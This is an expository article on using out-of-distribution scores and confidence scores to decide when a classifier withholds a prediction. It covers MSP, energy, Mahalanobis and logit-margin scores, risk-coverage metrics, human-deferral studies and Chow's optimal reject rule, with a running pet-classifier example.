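# Out-of-distribution scores as one input to the decision to withhold a prediction

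## Flagging an unusual input and withholding a prediction

A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. An ordinary classifier picks a class even for a picture unlike anything in its training data, often with high confidence. Out-of-distribution detection gives a score that estimates how different each input is from the training data. Selective prediction, also known as abstention or the reject option, lets a system withhold an answer that is likely to be wrong. Engineers often use the out-of-distribution score to decide when to withhold an answer, because models tend to make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. But models also get some unusual inputs right and some ordinary ones wrong, so a system that relies on this score alone will withhold some correct answers and give some wrong ones.

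### Three pictures for a pet classifier

Suppose a company trains a classifier on ordinary photographs of cats, dogs and rabbits. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another. The classifier then receives a blurred photograph of a cat, a cartoon cat and a picture of a car.

The blurred photograph is ID because the training set also contains bad photographs, but it is still a hard input, and the classifier may well answer "rabbit". The cartoon cat is OOD because the training set has no drawings, but "cat" is still the right answer. Researchers call this covariate shift, meaning that the input's appearance changes while one of the known classes still applies. The car is a case of semantic shift. It belongs to none of the three classes, so any answer the classifier gives is wrong. Xia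 and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, use nearly the same example, a car shown to a network that classifies kinds of pets. An input can also shift in both ways at once, as a cartoon car would, so *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes.

OOD inputs also differ in how far they lie from the training data. For the pet classifier, a fox would be near-OOD and a car far-OOD. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021) gives the example of a classifier for lions and tigers, for which a leopard is near-OOD and an aeroplane far-OOD. Near-OOD inputs are harder to detect.

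The boundary of "the distribution" is partly a matter of choice. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) leaves it to the application, and notes that most work in the field takes OOD to mean new classes. Usage is not settled for covariate shift. According to *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), some studies count every covariate-shifted input as ID and others count every one as OOD. In his university lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) counts a dog breed missing from the training set as OOD. Kim and colleagues point out that a classifier that only separates cats from dogs has no need to detect a new breed, whereas a classifier that names breeds does. These positions are compatible, since Valdenegro-Toro is describing the data and Kim and colleagues are asking what the classifier is for, but only the classifier's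 purpose can settle whether it should answer.

The decision to withhold a prediction can draw on an OOD score, which ranks inputs by how unlike the training data they are, and a confidence score, which ranks predictions by how likely they are to be right. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) can serve as both. Most neural classifiers end in a softmax function, which turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities that add up to one, and the MSP is the largest of these. If a classifier gives the blurred cat probabilities of 0.45 for rabbit, 0.40 for cat and 0.15 for dog, the MSP is 0.45. A low MSP suggests that the answer may be wrong, and researchers also read it as a sign that the input may be OOD. Other OOD scores ignore the classes and measure only how sparse the training data are around the input.

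Either kind of score needs a threshold before it can trigger a flag or a refusal. A flag is a warning attached to a prediction that the system still delivers, while a refusal withholds the prediction.

### Misclassified inputs change sides

A refusal system has to separate correct predictions from everything else, not just ID inputs from OOD inputs. Xia and Bouganis show the difference by splitting inputs into three groups: ID inputs that the model classifies correctly, ID inputs that it misclassifies, and OOD inputs. A detector should accept the blurred cat photograph because it is ID, even though the model's prediction of "rabbit" is wrong. A refusal system should withhold that prediction, just as it should withhold a prediction for the car.

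| Input and answer | Aim of detection | Aim of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp photograph of a cat, answer "cat" | Pass as ID | Answer |
| Blurred photograph of a cat, answer "rabbit" | Pass as ID | Withhold |
| Cartoon cat, answer "cat" | Depends on the study's definition of OOD | Answer |
| Cartoon cat, answer "dog" | Depends on the study's definition of OOD | Withhold |
| Car, any answer | Mark as OOD | Withhold |

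The hardest inputs to handle are those like the cartoon cat, which belong to a known class but look different from the training data. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that benchmarks either left such inputs out or treated them as out-of-distribution, and objected that this contradicts the primary goal of getting models to generalise beyond their training data. If a network can recognise a drawing of a cat, a safeguard that withholds its prediction discards a correct answer. *TrustLoRA* (2025) therefore aims to accept correctly classified inputs from known classes, shifted or not, and refuse the rest.

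Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, make the same criticism of how detectors are tested in general. Their example is a classifier for apes and bears that is shown ape breeds absent from its training data. People can disagree about whether these pictures are outliers and still check whether the classifier labelled them correctly. They argue that a method meant to catch a classifier's errors should be scored on those errors. Engineers who build runtime monitors, components that check a model's outputs while it operates, reached a similar conclusion. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, proposed judging monitors by the wrong predictions they discard, and warned that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety. They call the inputs a monitor should catch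 "out of model scope". *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) both take up the idea.

The regrouping affects which score to prefer. Xia and Bouganis compared MSP with the Energy score, which pools a network's raw outputs before softmax turns them into probabilities. They used a network trained on 200 classes of everyday images, with nature photographs as the OOD inputs. Energy separated ID from OOD better than MSP did. But most of the gain came from misclassified ID images, whose scores moved closer to those of correctly classified ones, while the gap between OOD images and correct predictions hardly changed. This improves detection but makes the score less useful for deciding when to withhold a prediction, because it separates the network's mistakes from its correct predictions less well. MSP does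 confuse some ID images with OOD ones, but the network misclassifies most of these anyway, and withholding those predictions does no harm.

### What a flag and a refusal leave to others

A flag leaves the decision with whoever receives the prediction. A person can look again, seek a second opinion or ignore the warning, but software will do nothing with it unless someone has programmed a response. If the prediction is withheld, a person must start from the raw input and an automated system needs a fallback. The experimental evidence does not support the view that a flag is the gentler option, even though it gives the recipient strictly more information.

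Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people to judge whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. An AI system had deferred to humans on all of these photographs because its confidence fell in an unreliable range. Participants saw some photographs with no message, some with only a notice that the AI had deferred, some with only the AI's prediction, and some with both. Accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% with only the deferral notice, which is a refusal in the sense used here. Showing the prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. The published averages imply an accuracy of roughly 59% when participants saw both the notice and the prediction, which together are in effect a flag.

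The reason seems to be that the same images were hard for both people and the model. Most people already agreed with the model when it was right, so its prediction could add little. They were close to guessing on the images it got wrong, and seeing a confident-looking wrong answer made them less accurate. The researchers had chosen the images so that the model was right on exactly half, which was not far from its 57.7% accuracy on all the images it deferred. Its accuracy on those it kept was 97.8%. The researchers did not expect the pattern to carry over to every dataset or to experts.

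Withholding a prediction can also affect the clinician's decision. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 259 clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes that can occur together. On the decisions where the AI tended to be wrong, clinicians working alone chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw the AI's wrong predictions with no warning. When the AI withheld those predictions and clinicians were told that it had done so, accuracy rose to 55%, but the mix of errors changed. In 42% of cases, clinicians failed to treat a condition that was present, compared with 31% when they worked alone.

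The choice of which predictions to withhold was close to ideal, since the researchers used the known diagnoses to make it and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction for a condition as evidence that the condition was absent, although every participant in that group had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. So a simulation that assumes people behave after a withheld prediction exactly as they would with no AI will probably make the system look better than it is.

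A score that is good enough for flagging an input may also be too weak to decide alone whether to withhold a prediction, because a false alarm does more harm when it withholds a prediction. Suppose the pet classifier receives 1,000 pictures, ten of which show cars, and the threshold passes 95% of the pet photographs. Even if the score catches all ten cars, it also catches about fifty pets. If the system only flags these pictures, someone has to check about sixty of them. If it withholds its predictions, about fifty pet owners get no answer, and many of those answers may have been right. Covariate shift adds to the false alarms. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) examined seven detectors and found that they could not reject a large share of images from new classes without also rejecting a large share of altered images that the model had classified correctly. In the pet example, a threshold strict enough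 to reject the cars will also reject the cartoon cats.

An out-of-distribution score can also miss unusual inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. The network's uncertainty separated the two almost perfectly overall, but some of the clothing still received very low uncertainty. A score computed without reference to the classifier also cannot be adjusted in light of the classifier's mistakes. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the reason why a stand-alone filter often rejects inputs less effectively than one that can use the classifier's output.

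### Measures

A small example shows how researchers score these systems. A test set contains 80 photographs of pets, of which the classifier labels 70 correctly and 10 wrongly, and 20 pictures of cars. At some threshold, the system answers 70 of the 100 inputs, including 63 pets it labels correctly, 4 pets it labels wrongly and 3 cars.

Coverage, the share of inputs that receive a prediction, is 70%. Selective risk is the average loss on the predictions given. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, selective risk is 7 out of 70, or 10%, compared with 30% if the system had answered every input. The system also withheld seven answers that would have been right, called false refusals. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) instead computes coverage over in-distribution inputs only, which gives 67 out of 80, or 84%. Its "false reject" covers every in-distribution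 input that doesn't receive a correct prediction, which gives 17 here rather than 7.

Different kinds of mistakes can have different weights. Xia and Bouganis give a weight of β, between 0 and 1, to each accepted ID input that the model misclassifies and 1 − β to each accepted OOD input. With β at 0.25, the four misclassified pets add 1 in total and the three cars add 2.25, so the selective risk is 3.25/70, or about 0.046.

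Tightening the threshold usually lowers both coverage and risk. If the system answered only 40 of 100 inputs and made 2 mistakes, it would have 40% coverage and 5% risk. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under this curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. AURC depends heavily on what is in the test set. For plain MSP on a benchmark of everyday images, Kim and colleagues report an AURC of 0.042 with ID images alone and 0.586 with OOD images added. Much of that increase reflects the test set's mix of about 35,000 OOD images and 10,000 ID ones, with which even a perfect ranking would run out of correct answers at low coverage. In deployment, nobody controls the proportion of OOD inputs, and it is usually unknown.

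AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the chance that a score places a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 50%. Suppose two cars have OOD scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three pets have 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The car has the higher score in five of the six car-pet pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. When the task is to tell right answers from wrong ones, the positive and negative cases differ between classifiers, because each classifier makes its own mistakes. As Jaeger and colleagues note, a method can raise its AUROC by making the classifier worse, provided the extra errors are easy to spot.

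The false positive rate at 95% recall is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. In the example, this threshold accepts 76 of the 80 pets, and if it also accepts 8 of the 20 cars, the rate is 40%. The rate can be poor even when the AUROC seems acceptable. On near-OOD images in the same benchmark, Kim and colleagues measured an AUROC of 77.5% for MSP and a false positive rate of 82%.

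### How two literatures became one problem

Hendrickx and colleagues trace the reject option to 1970, when Chow and Hellman each studied classifiers that can withhold a prediction. Chow's rule is to withhold it when the probability of the most likely class falls below a cut-off, which depends on how bad a wrong prediction is compared with no prediction. Later researchers distinguished ambiguity rejection, for inputs like the blurred cat, from novelty rejection, for inputs like the car.

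Deep learning researchers came to treat flagging unusual inputs and withholding predictions as separate problems. OOD detection became its own field after researchers noticed how confidently neural networks classify inputs from classes absent from their training data. In 2017, Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that maximum softmax probability (MSP) was a workable baseline for detecting both misclassified and OOD inputs, but later research mostly pursued one task or the other. Researchers studying misclassification tested only on in-distribution data, while those studying OOD detection measured only how well a score distinguished one dataset from another.

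In 2021 Kim and colleagues argued that flagging unusual inputs and withholding predictions were the same task, which they named "unknown detection". They defined an unknown as any input that the model gets wrong or could not possibly get right. They tested ten methods on this combined task, and some OOD detectors did worse than the MSP baseline. ODIN, which rescales the softmax and slightly alters the input, roughly matched or beat MSP at detecting each of five OOD datasets in their smaller benchmark. But its joint AURC was worse, 0.802 against 0.773, because it separated right from wrong answers less well on ID images. An average of five ordinary networks performed best, partly because it made fewer mistakes.

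Xia and Bouganis (2022) renamed the problem selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data (SCOD), to keep attention on the classifier that the refusals are supposed to help. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) kept the name and formalised the problem as choosing a classifier and a refusal rule that minimise a weighted sum of wrong answers on ID inputs and accepted OOD inputs, subject to a limit on how many inputs the system may refuse. All three papers count every accepted OOD input as an error. This is reasonable for a car, which belongs to none of the model's classes, but not for a cartoon cat that the model labels correctly.

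Li and colleagues observe that most work still treats flagging unusual inputs and withholding predictions as separate tasks, and that most joint methods use a single score. They use one score for how familiar the input looks and another for how confident the prediction looks, and accept a prediction only if both scores meet their thresholds. In their tests, the second score helped a lot with far-OOD inputs but very little with near-OOD ones.

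## What out-of-distribution scores measure and how well they find errors

Most layers of a neural image classifier convert a picture into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features. The final layer combines the features into one raw output for each class, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. OOD scores differ mainly in which of these stages they use.

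In the table below, z is an input's feature vector, vᵢ is its logit for class i, and pᵢ is the probability of that class. All scores are signed so that a higher score means a more familiar input or a more confident prediction.

| Score | Stage | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Probabilities | max pᵢ | How probable is the top class? |
| Negative entropy | Probabilities | Σ pᵢ log pᵢ | How concentrated are the probabilities? |
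| Maximum logit | Logits | max vᵢ | How strong is the evidence for the top class? |
| Energy | Logits | log Σ exp(vᵢ) | How strong is the evidence for the known classes together? |
| Logit margin | Logits | largest v − second-largest v | How far ahead is the top class? |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features | −min (z − μᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μᵢ) | How close are the features to a class average? |
| k-nearest neighbours (KNN) | Features | −(distance to the k-th nearest training example) | Are there training examples nearby? |
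| Residual | Features | −‖z − Pz‖ | How well do the usual directions of variation account for the features? |
| ViM | Features and logits | energy + c × residual | Is the evidence strong and are the features ordinary? |

### How the scores work

MSP and entropy measure the uncertainty in the network's choice between classes. The blurred cat's probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 have an entropy of 1.01, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes. If "rabbit" stayed at 0.45 and the other two classes were each at 0.275, MSP would stay the same but entropy would rise to 1.07.

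The probabilities have to add up to one even when no class fits, so an unfamiliar input can still get a high MSP. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) explain how this happens far from the training data, building on a proof by Hein and colleagues about networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions, some of them infinite, and within each region every logit changes at a constant rate. As an input moves outwards through an infinite region, the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others keeps widening. If there are two logits, 2x and x, the top probability is 73% at x = 1 and above 99.99% at x = 10.

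Pixel values have limits, so the proof does not apply directly to images. But Vernekar and colleagues found the same behaviour at moderate distances in a two-dimensional toy problem with two classes. They trained a network to be uncertain about OOD points close to the classes, but it was still very confident about many points further out. A network with an extra "reject" class handled those points correctly.

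Maximum logit and energy use the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 10, 8 and 6, with an MSP of 0.87, but the maximum logit rises from 5 to 10 and energy from 5.14 to 10.14. These scores should help if a picture of a car produces low logits for cat, dog and rabbit, even when one of them is clearly ahead of the others.

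The Mahalanobis score compares an input's features with the average features of each class, μᵢ. The matrix S describes how widely the training features spread in each direction, so a deviation counts for more in directions where they vary little. A deviation of 4 adds 16 to the squared distance in a direction with a variance of 1, but only 1 in a direction with a variance of 16. KNN makes no assumption about the shape of each class and uses the distance to nearby training examples. Neither score depends on the margin by which the network chose its answer.

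Residual relies on training features varying mostly in a limited number of directions. P keeps the part of z that lies in those directions, and the score measures what is left over. If the training features all lay on the floor of a room, the residual of a new input would be its height above the floor, wherever it was in the room. Xia and Bouganis kept 1,000 directions for feature vectors with more than 1,500 numbers and 512 for shorter ones. ViM (virtual-logit matching) adds this measure, weighted by c, to energy.

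### Uncertain labels and unusual features

None of these scores directly estimates whether an input came from a different distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a basic flaw that better formulas can't fix. Logit-based scores measure how unsure the network is about which known class to choose, and feature-based scores measure how far the input's features are from those of the training data. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns only what distinguishes cats from dogs, so it may confidently label a picture of an aeroplane as one or the other if the picture contains one of the distinguishing features.

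Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which classified 95% of test images correctly. They then gave it images of dogs, which it had not been trained to distinguish from cats, and the features of the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the in-distribution images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

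Li and colleagues next estimated how much of this error is unavoidable. They trained an "oracle" on the features of each of four networks that had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The oracle was a linear classifier that learned to separate ID from OOD images using labelled examples of both, which ordinary detectors don't have. It still could not separate them cleanly on the harder OOD datasets. Even with a far larger network, pre-trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the 1,000. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. But a detector that has seen no OOD examples is unlikely to do better than the oracle.

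Ordinary detectors also lose accuracy because they are built without information about which features distinguish OOD inputs. When Li and colleagues used the OOD images to choose the most useful directions in feature space, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. However, the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on photographs of textures and of plants and animals. An engineer who doesn't know what the unusual inputs will look like can't choose the right directions in advance.

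Logit-based scores instead struggle with ID images that are hard to label and OOD images that networks label confidently. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so networks are unsure how to label them. The scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. They also failed on photographs of striped textures, which the networks labeled as confidently as ID images. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, an MSP threshold that accepted 95% of ID images also accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average. The equivalent thresholds for maximum logit, energy and entropy all accepted more than 60%.

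Modelling the training data directly does not avoid the problem. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns how common each breed is will rate a typical dog as about 100 times more unusual than a typical cat, and this difference does not help it detect other animals. A detector needs the density ratio, which depends on an OOD distribution that is usually unknown.

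This criticism applies only partly to withholding a prediction, because uncertainty about the label is a good reason to withhold one even though it is a poor sign that the input is OOD.

A missed covariate shift can be harmless. Li and colleagues tested a published version of the language model BART that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the 95% threshold, MSP accepted 96% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. MSP failed to detect the shift, but the model can still answer correctly because SNLI uses the same three labels.

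The criticism fully applies when the network assigns an input from a new class to a known class with high confidence. If the features of dogs overlap with those of cats, no rule based on those features can refuse the dogs without also refusing many cats. Some attempts to improve detection can also make predictions worse. Outlier exposure, for example, trains a network to be uncertain about a collection of OOD examples. In Li and colleagues' test, it improved detection on most datasets with new classes but reduced accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%.

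### Telling correct predictions from mistakes

In the comparison introduced in the previous section, Xia and Bouganis measured how well each score separated a classifier's correct predictions from its mistakes and, separately, from images in nine OOD datasets. They trained the classifier, a standard image network called ResNet-50, five times on 200 ImageNet classes. It misclassified 19% of ID test images. The acceptance rates below use a threshold that accepts 95% of correct ID predictions.

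| Score | AUROC, ID mistakes | ID mistakes accepted | AUROC, OOD images | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4% | 52% | 91.0% | 43% |
| Entropy | 90.1% | 54% | 91.8% | 38% |
| Energy | 82.1% | 70% | 92.1% | 35% |
| ViM | 80.6% | 78% | 92.3% | 38% |
| Residual | 47.6% | 96% | 58.5% | 79% |

Energy and ViM are slightly better than MSP at finding OOD images but much worse at finding mistakes. This is probably because training pushes the softmax probabilities towards the true probability of each class given the image. The MSP is therefore an estimate of the probability that the prediction is correct, and scores that move away from it lose some of that information. Residual loses all of it, because a misclassified image of a cat can have ordinary features.

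The network makes about 190 mistakes on every 1,000 ID inputs. Energy is 8.4 points worse than MSP at finding these mistakes and 1.1 points better at finding OOD inputs. By a rough calculation, energy would have the higher overall AUROC only if the system received nearly eight OOD inputs for every mistake, or about 1,500 for every 1,000 ID inputs. Entropy has a much smaller disadvantage at finding mistakes and overtakes MSP at about 80 OOD inputs per 1,000 ID inputs. These figures treat all errors as equally serious. If answering OOD inputs were more serious than making mistakes on ID inputs, fewer OOD inputs would be needed.

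The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On images of random noise, ViM accepted 0.3% and MSP 57%. On images from classes closely related to the 200 training classes, ViM accepted 80% and MSP 60%. When Xia and Bouganis varied the proportion of OOD images and the penalty for accepting them, energy and ViM could clearly beat MSP on the more distant datasets, but they always did worse on the closer ones. A score's performance on noise is therefore a poor guide to its performance on near-OOD inputs. Xia and Bouganis designed their own method, SIRC, to add feature information without losing what softmax provides.

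A smaller test gave a similar result. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on ID images only. MSP and entropy each detected its errors with an AUROC of 92.3%, compared with 82.2% for the distance between an input's features and the average features of its predicted class. A regression that combined all three reached only 88.1%. The distance measure was deliberately simple and the experiment used a single training run, so the result is weak evidence about better distance measures.

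Distance-based scores find errors much better when they take the classifier's mistakes into account. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) splits the training examples into those the network classified correctly and those it misclassified. Its version of the Mahalanobis score measures how much closer an input is to the first group than to the second, and it adapts KNN in the same way. Both were tested on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, using ImageNet and six covariate-shifted variants. The average AURC fell from 0.113 to 0.065 for Mahalanobis and from 0.098 to 0.059 for KNN, compared with 0.084 for MSP. The features were the same in both versions, so much of the ordinary scores' weakness must come from what they measure. The new versions require labelled examples, including enough that the network gets wrong.

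### The logit margin as a single score

The logit margin needs no such examples. LeCun and colleagues used it in 1989 in a rule for rejecting handwritten digits. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) proposed it as a single score for catching in-distribution mistakes, inputs from new classes and mistakes caused by covariate shift.

Liang and colleagues object to MSP mainly because it depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all logits by the same positive number changes no predictions, but it can change which predictions MSP ranks as most reliable. Suppose one input has logits of 10, 9 and 0, and another has 10, 8.5 and 8.5. Their MSPs are 0.73 and 0.69, so MSP ranks the first as more reliable. If all the logits double, the MSPs become 0.88 and 0.91, and the order reverses. The margins between the top two logits are 1 and 1.5, so the margin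 ranks the second input higher at any scale. Liang and colleagues prove that as the scale grows, the MSP and entropy rankings approach the margin ranking.

They tested the idea on EVA, an image network with 88.8% accuracy on ImageNet. The table gives the AURC, where lower is better.

| Score | ID only | ID and new classes | ID, new classes and covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 0.024 | 0.117 | 0.054 |
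| MSP | 0.034 | 0.126 | 0.066 |
| KNN | 0.046 | 0.108 | 0.072 |
| ViM | 0.083 | 0.134 | 0.107 |
| Energy | 0.069 | 0.181 | 0.118 |

The margin's advantage was largest at low coverage, which matters most for a system that answers only when its confidence is very high. With new classes in the test set, selective risk averaged over coverage levels up to 10% was 1.0% for the margin, 1.2% for KNN and 13.1% for MSP, so many of the predictions that MSP ranked highest were wrong.

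The last column of the table mostly measures how well a score finds mistakes on corrupted images, because about 93% of that test set consists of artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs and less than 2% comes from new classes. The margin had no clear advantage outside ImageNet. Its AURC was 0.100 against 0.101 for MSP on wildlife photographs from familiar and new locations combined, and 0.142 against 0.140 on Amazon reviews by familiar and new users combined.

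Heng and Soh later found similar results. The margin's average AURC was 0.057 on CLIP and 0.041 on EVA, compared with 0.084 and 0.054 for MSP. On Amazon reviews, MSP was again slightly ahead. They also worked out that MSP would rank predictions perfectly if it equaled the true probability that the prediction is right. The margin would do so if, in addition, the classes below the top two had almost no probability. Real networks rarely meet the first condition, so the margin can do better in practice.

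With two classes, the margin and MSP always rank predictions in the same order, because the MSP depends only on the gap between the two logits. This helps explain a result in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), which tested selective classifiers on a two-class toy problem and on detecting cancer in tissue images from a new hospital. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number, made the probabilities more accurate but did not improve the choice of which predictions to withhold, because it leaves the ranking unchanged when there are only two classes. Averaging several networks improved the ranking, but the classifiers still became more confidently wrong as the shift grew.

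The margin may also discard evidence that no available answer is right. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that rank candidate answers, and treats each candidate's score as the sum of a part shared by all candidates for that input and a part specific to the candidate. The margin is the highest score minus the second-highest, so it removes the shared part, which helps if that part is noise. On very rare diseases, Exomiser, a tool that ranks genes that could explain a patient's symptoms, was right in 13.3% of cases overall and in 29.0% of cases among the 10% with the largest margins. The top score alone gave no reliable way to choose cases.

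But the shared part can also indicate whether the list contains a right answer at all. Jiang and colleagues tested this with a system that searches for scientific abstracts relevant to a claim, after removing the relevant abstracts for some of the claims. The margin was the best or nearly the best score for judging whether the top result was relevant, but the worst of three for detecting that no relevant abstract remained. The same problem arises when a pet classifier is shown a car, because none of its classes is correct. Like the margin, MSP and entropy depend only on differences between logits, so they discard the shared part, whereas energy and maximum logit keep it. That may be why energy detected OOD images slightly better than MSP did in Xia and Bouganis's test. On EVA, however, energy did worse than the margin even with new classes present.

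Jiang and colleagues prove that the scores alone are not enough to determine whether the margin or the top score is the better choice. Suppose the two are independent and each is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one setting the top answer is right whenever the margin is above one half, and in another it is right whenever the top score is above one half. The scores have the same distribution in both settings, and accuracy is 50% in each. If the system answers the half of its inputs with the highest margins, its accuracy on them is 100% in the first setting and 50% in the second. Choosing by top score reverses these results. To tell which setting applies, an engineer needs labelled examples or some other information beyond the scores.

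## The best refusal rule when the probabilities are known

MSP, energy and the other scores are rough estimates of quantities that nobody knows exactly. If an engineer did know how often each input occurs among ID and among OOD inputs, and how likely each class is for a given ID input, they could find the best refusal rule by comparing the expected loss from answering with the expected loss from refusing.

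### Chow's rule

Chow's 1970 model has no OOD inputs. A right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and a refusal has a fixed loss, ε. If the most likely class has probability p, the average loss from answering is 1 − p, so the system should refuse when 1 − p is greater than ε. If ε is 0.1, it should answer only when p is at least 0.9.

The same comparison works when some mistakes are worse than others. Researchers call the average loss of an answer for a given input its conditional risk. The blurred cat has probabilities of 0.45 for rabbit, 0.40 for cat and 0.15 for dog. If mistaking a cat for a rabbit has a loss of 4 and every other mistake has a loss of 1, the conditional risk is 0.40 × 4 + 0.15 × 1 = 1.75 for "rabbit" and 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 for "cat". So "cat" is the better answer even though "rabbit" is more probable, but the system should still refuse to answer if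 the loss for refusing is less than 0.60.

It can be hard to measure a refusal and a mistake on the same scale, for example when a mistake harms a patient and a refusal takes up a doctor's time. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compared Chow's model, which needs such a scale, with two that don't. One answers as many inputs as possible while keeping selective risk below a limit. The other minimises selective risk while answering at least a given share of inputs. They proved that the best rule in all three models is a threshold on the conditional risk. The models differ only in where the threshold lies and how they treat inputs exactly at it. Suppose a system has to answer 80% of inputs, and 70% have a conditional risk below some value while another 20% have exactly that value. It should answer the 70% and a random half of the 20%. The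 result also holds for an imperfect classifier, as long as the conditional risk is that of the answers it actually gives.

### Adding OOD inputs

Narasimhan and colleagues extended the model to a mixture of ID and OOD inputs. Withholding an answer on an ID input costs c_in, answering an OOD input costs c_out, and a wrong answer on an ID input costs 1 − c_in − c_out. Refusing an OOD input is free. The total cost to minimise is

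(1 − c_in − c_out) × P_in(answered and wrong) + c_in × P_in(refused) + c_out × P_out(answered),

where P_in is a probability under the ID distribution and P_out one under the OOD distribution.

The system can decide on each input separately, so it is enough to compare the two options at a single input x. Let p be the probability of the top class among ID inputs that look like x. Answering adds (1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p) × P_in(x) + c_out × P_out(x) to the total, and refusing adds c_in × P_in(x). Dividing both by P_in(x) gives the best rule, which is to refuse when

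(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p) + c_out × P_out(x) / P_in(x) > c_in.

The fraction is the density ratio. It is above 1 when x is more likely under the OOD distribution than under the ID distribution. If P_in(x) is zero, the system should always refuse, because x cannot be an ID input and refusing loses no correct answers. When the system answers, the best answer is still the most probable known class, so OOD inputs change only the decision to refuse.

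If c_out is zero, the second term disappears and the rule becomes Chow's rule, 1 − p > c_in / (1 − c_in), where the right-hand side is the penalty for a refusal divided by the penalty for a mistake. If c_in and c_out add up to one, mistakes on ID inputs carry no penalty, so the first term disappears. The rule is then pure OOD detection, and the system should refuse when the density ratio is above c_in / c_out.

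Between these extremes, both terms affect the decision. If c_in is 0.1 and c_out is 0.2, the penalty for a wrong answer on an ID input is 0.7, and the system should refuse when 0.7 × (1 − p) + 0.2 × ratio is above 0.1.

| Top-class probability | Density ratio | Error term | OOD term | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.034 | Answer |
| 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.014 | 0.120 | 0.134 | Refuse |
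| 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.140 | 0.010 | 0.150 | Refuse |
| 0.88 | 0.4 | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.164 | Refuse |

The second input might be a picture that is almost certainly a cat if it shows a pet at all, but could also be a lynx. The third is a poor photograph of a pet. The fourth has both problems to a moderate degree, and its sum is the highest of the four, although it would pass either test alone. If the density ratio were zero, the system would answer whenever p was above about 0.857, and if p were 1, it would answer whenever the ratio was below 0.5.

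On a plot of the chance of error against the density ratio, the best rule accepts inputs in a triangle, bounded by the axes and a straight line from an error of 0.143 on one axis to a ratio of 0.5 on the other. A system that uses 0.143 and 0.5 as separate limits accepts inputs in a whole rectangle, including the half of the rectangle beyond the line. Tightening the limits shrinks the rectangle, but it either still extends beyond the line or leaves out part of the triangle.

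### The share of OOD inputs

The probability that an input is OOD depends on both the density ratio and how common OOD inputs are. A ratio of 0.4 means a 29% chance that the input is OOD if half of all inputs are OOD, but only about a 4% chance if one in ten is.

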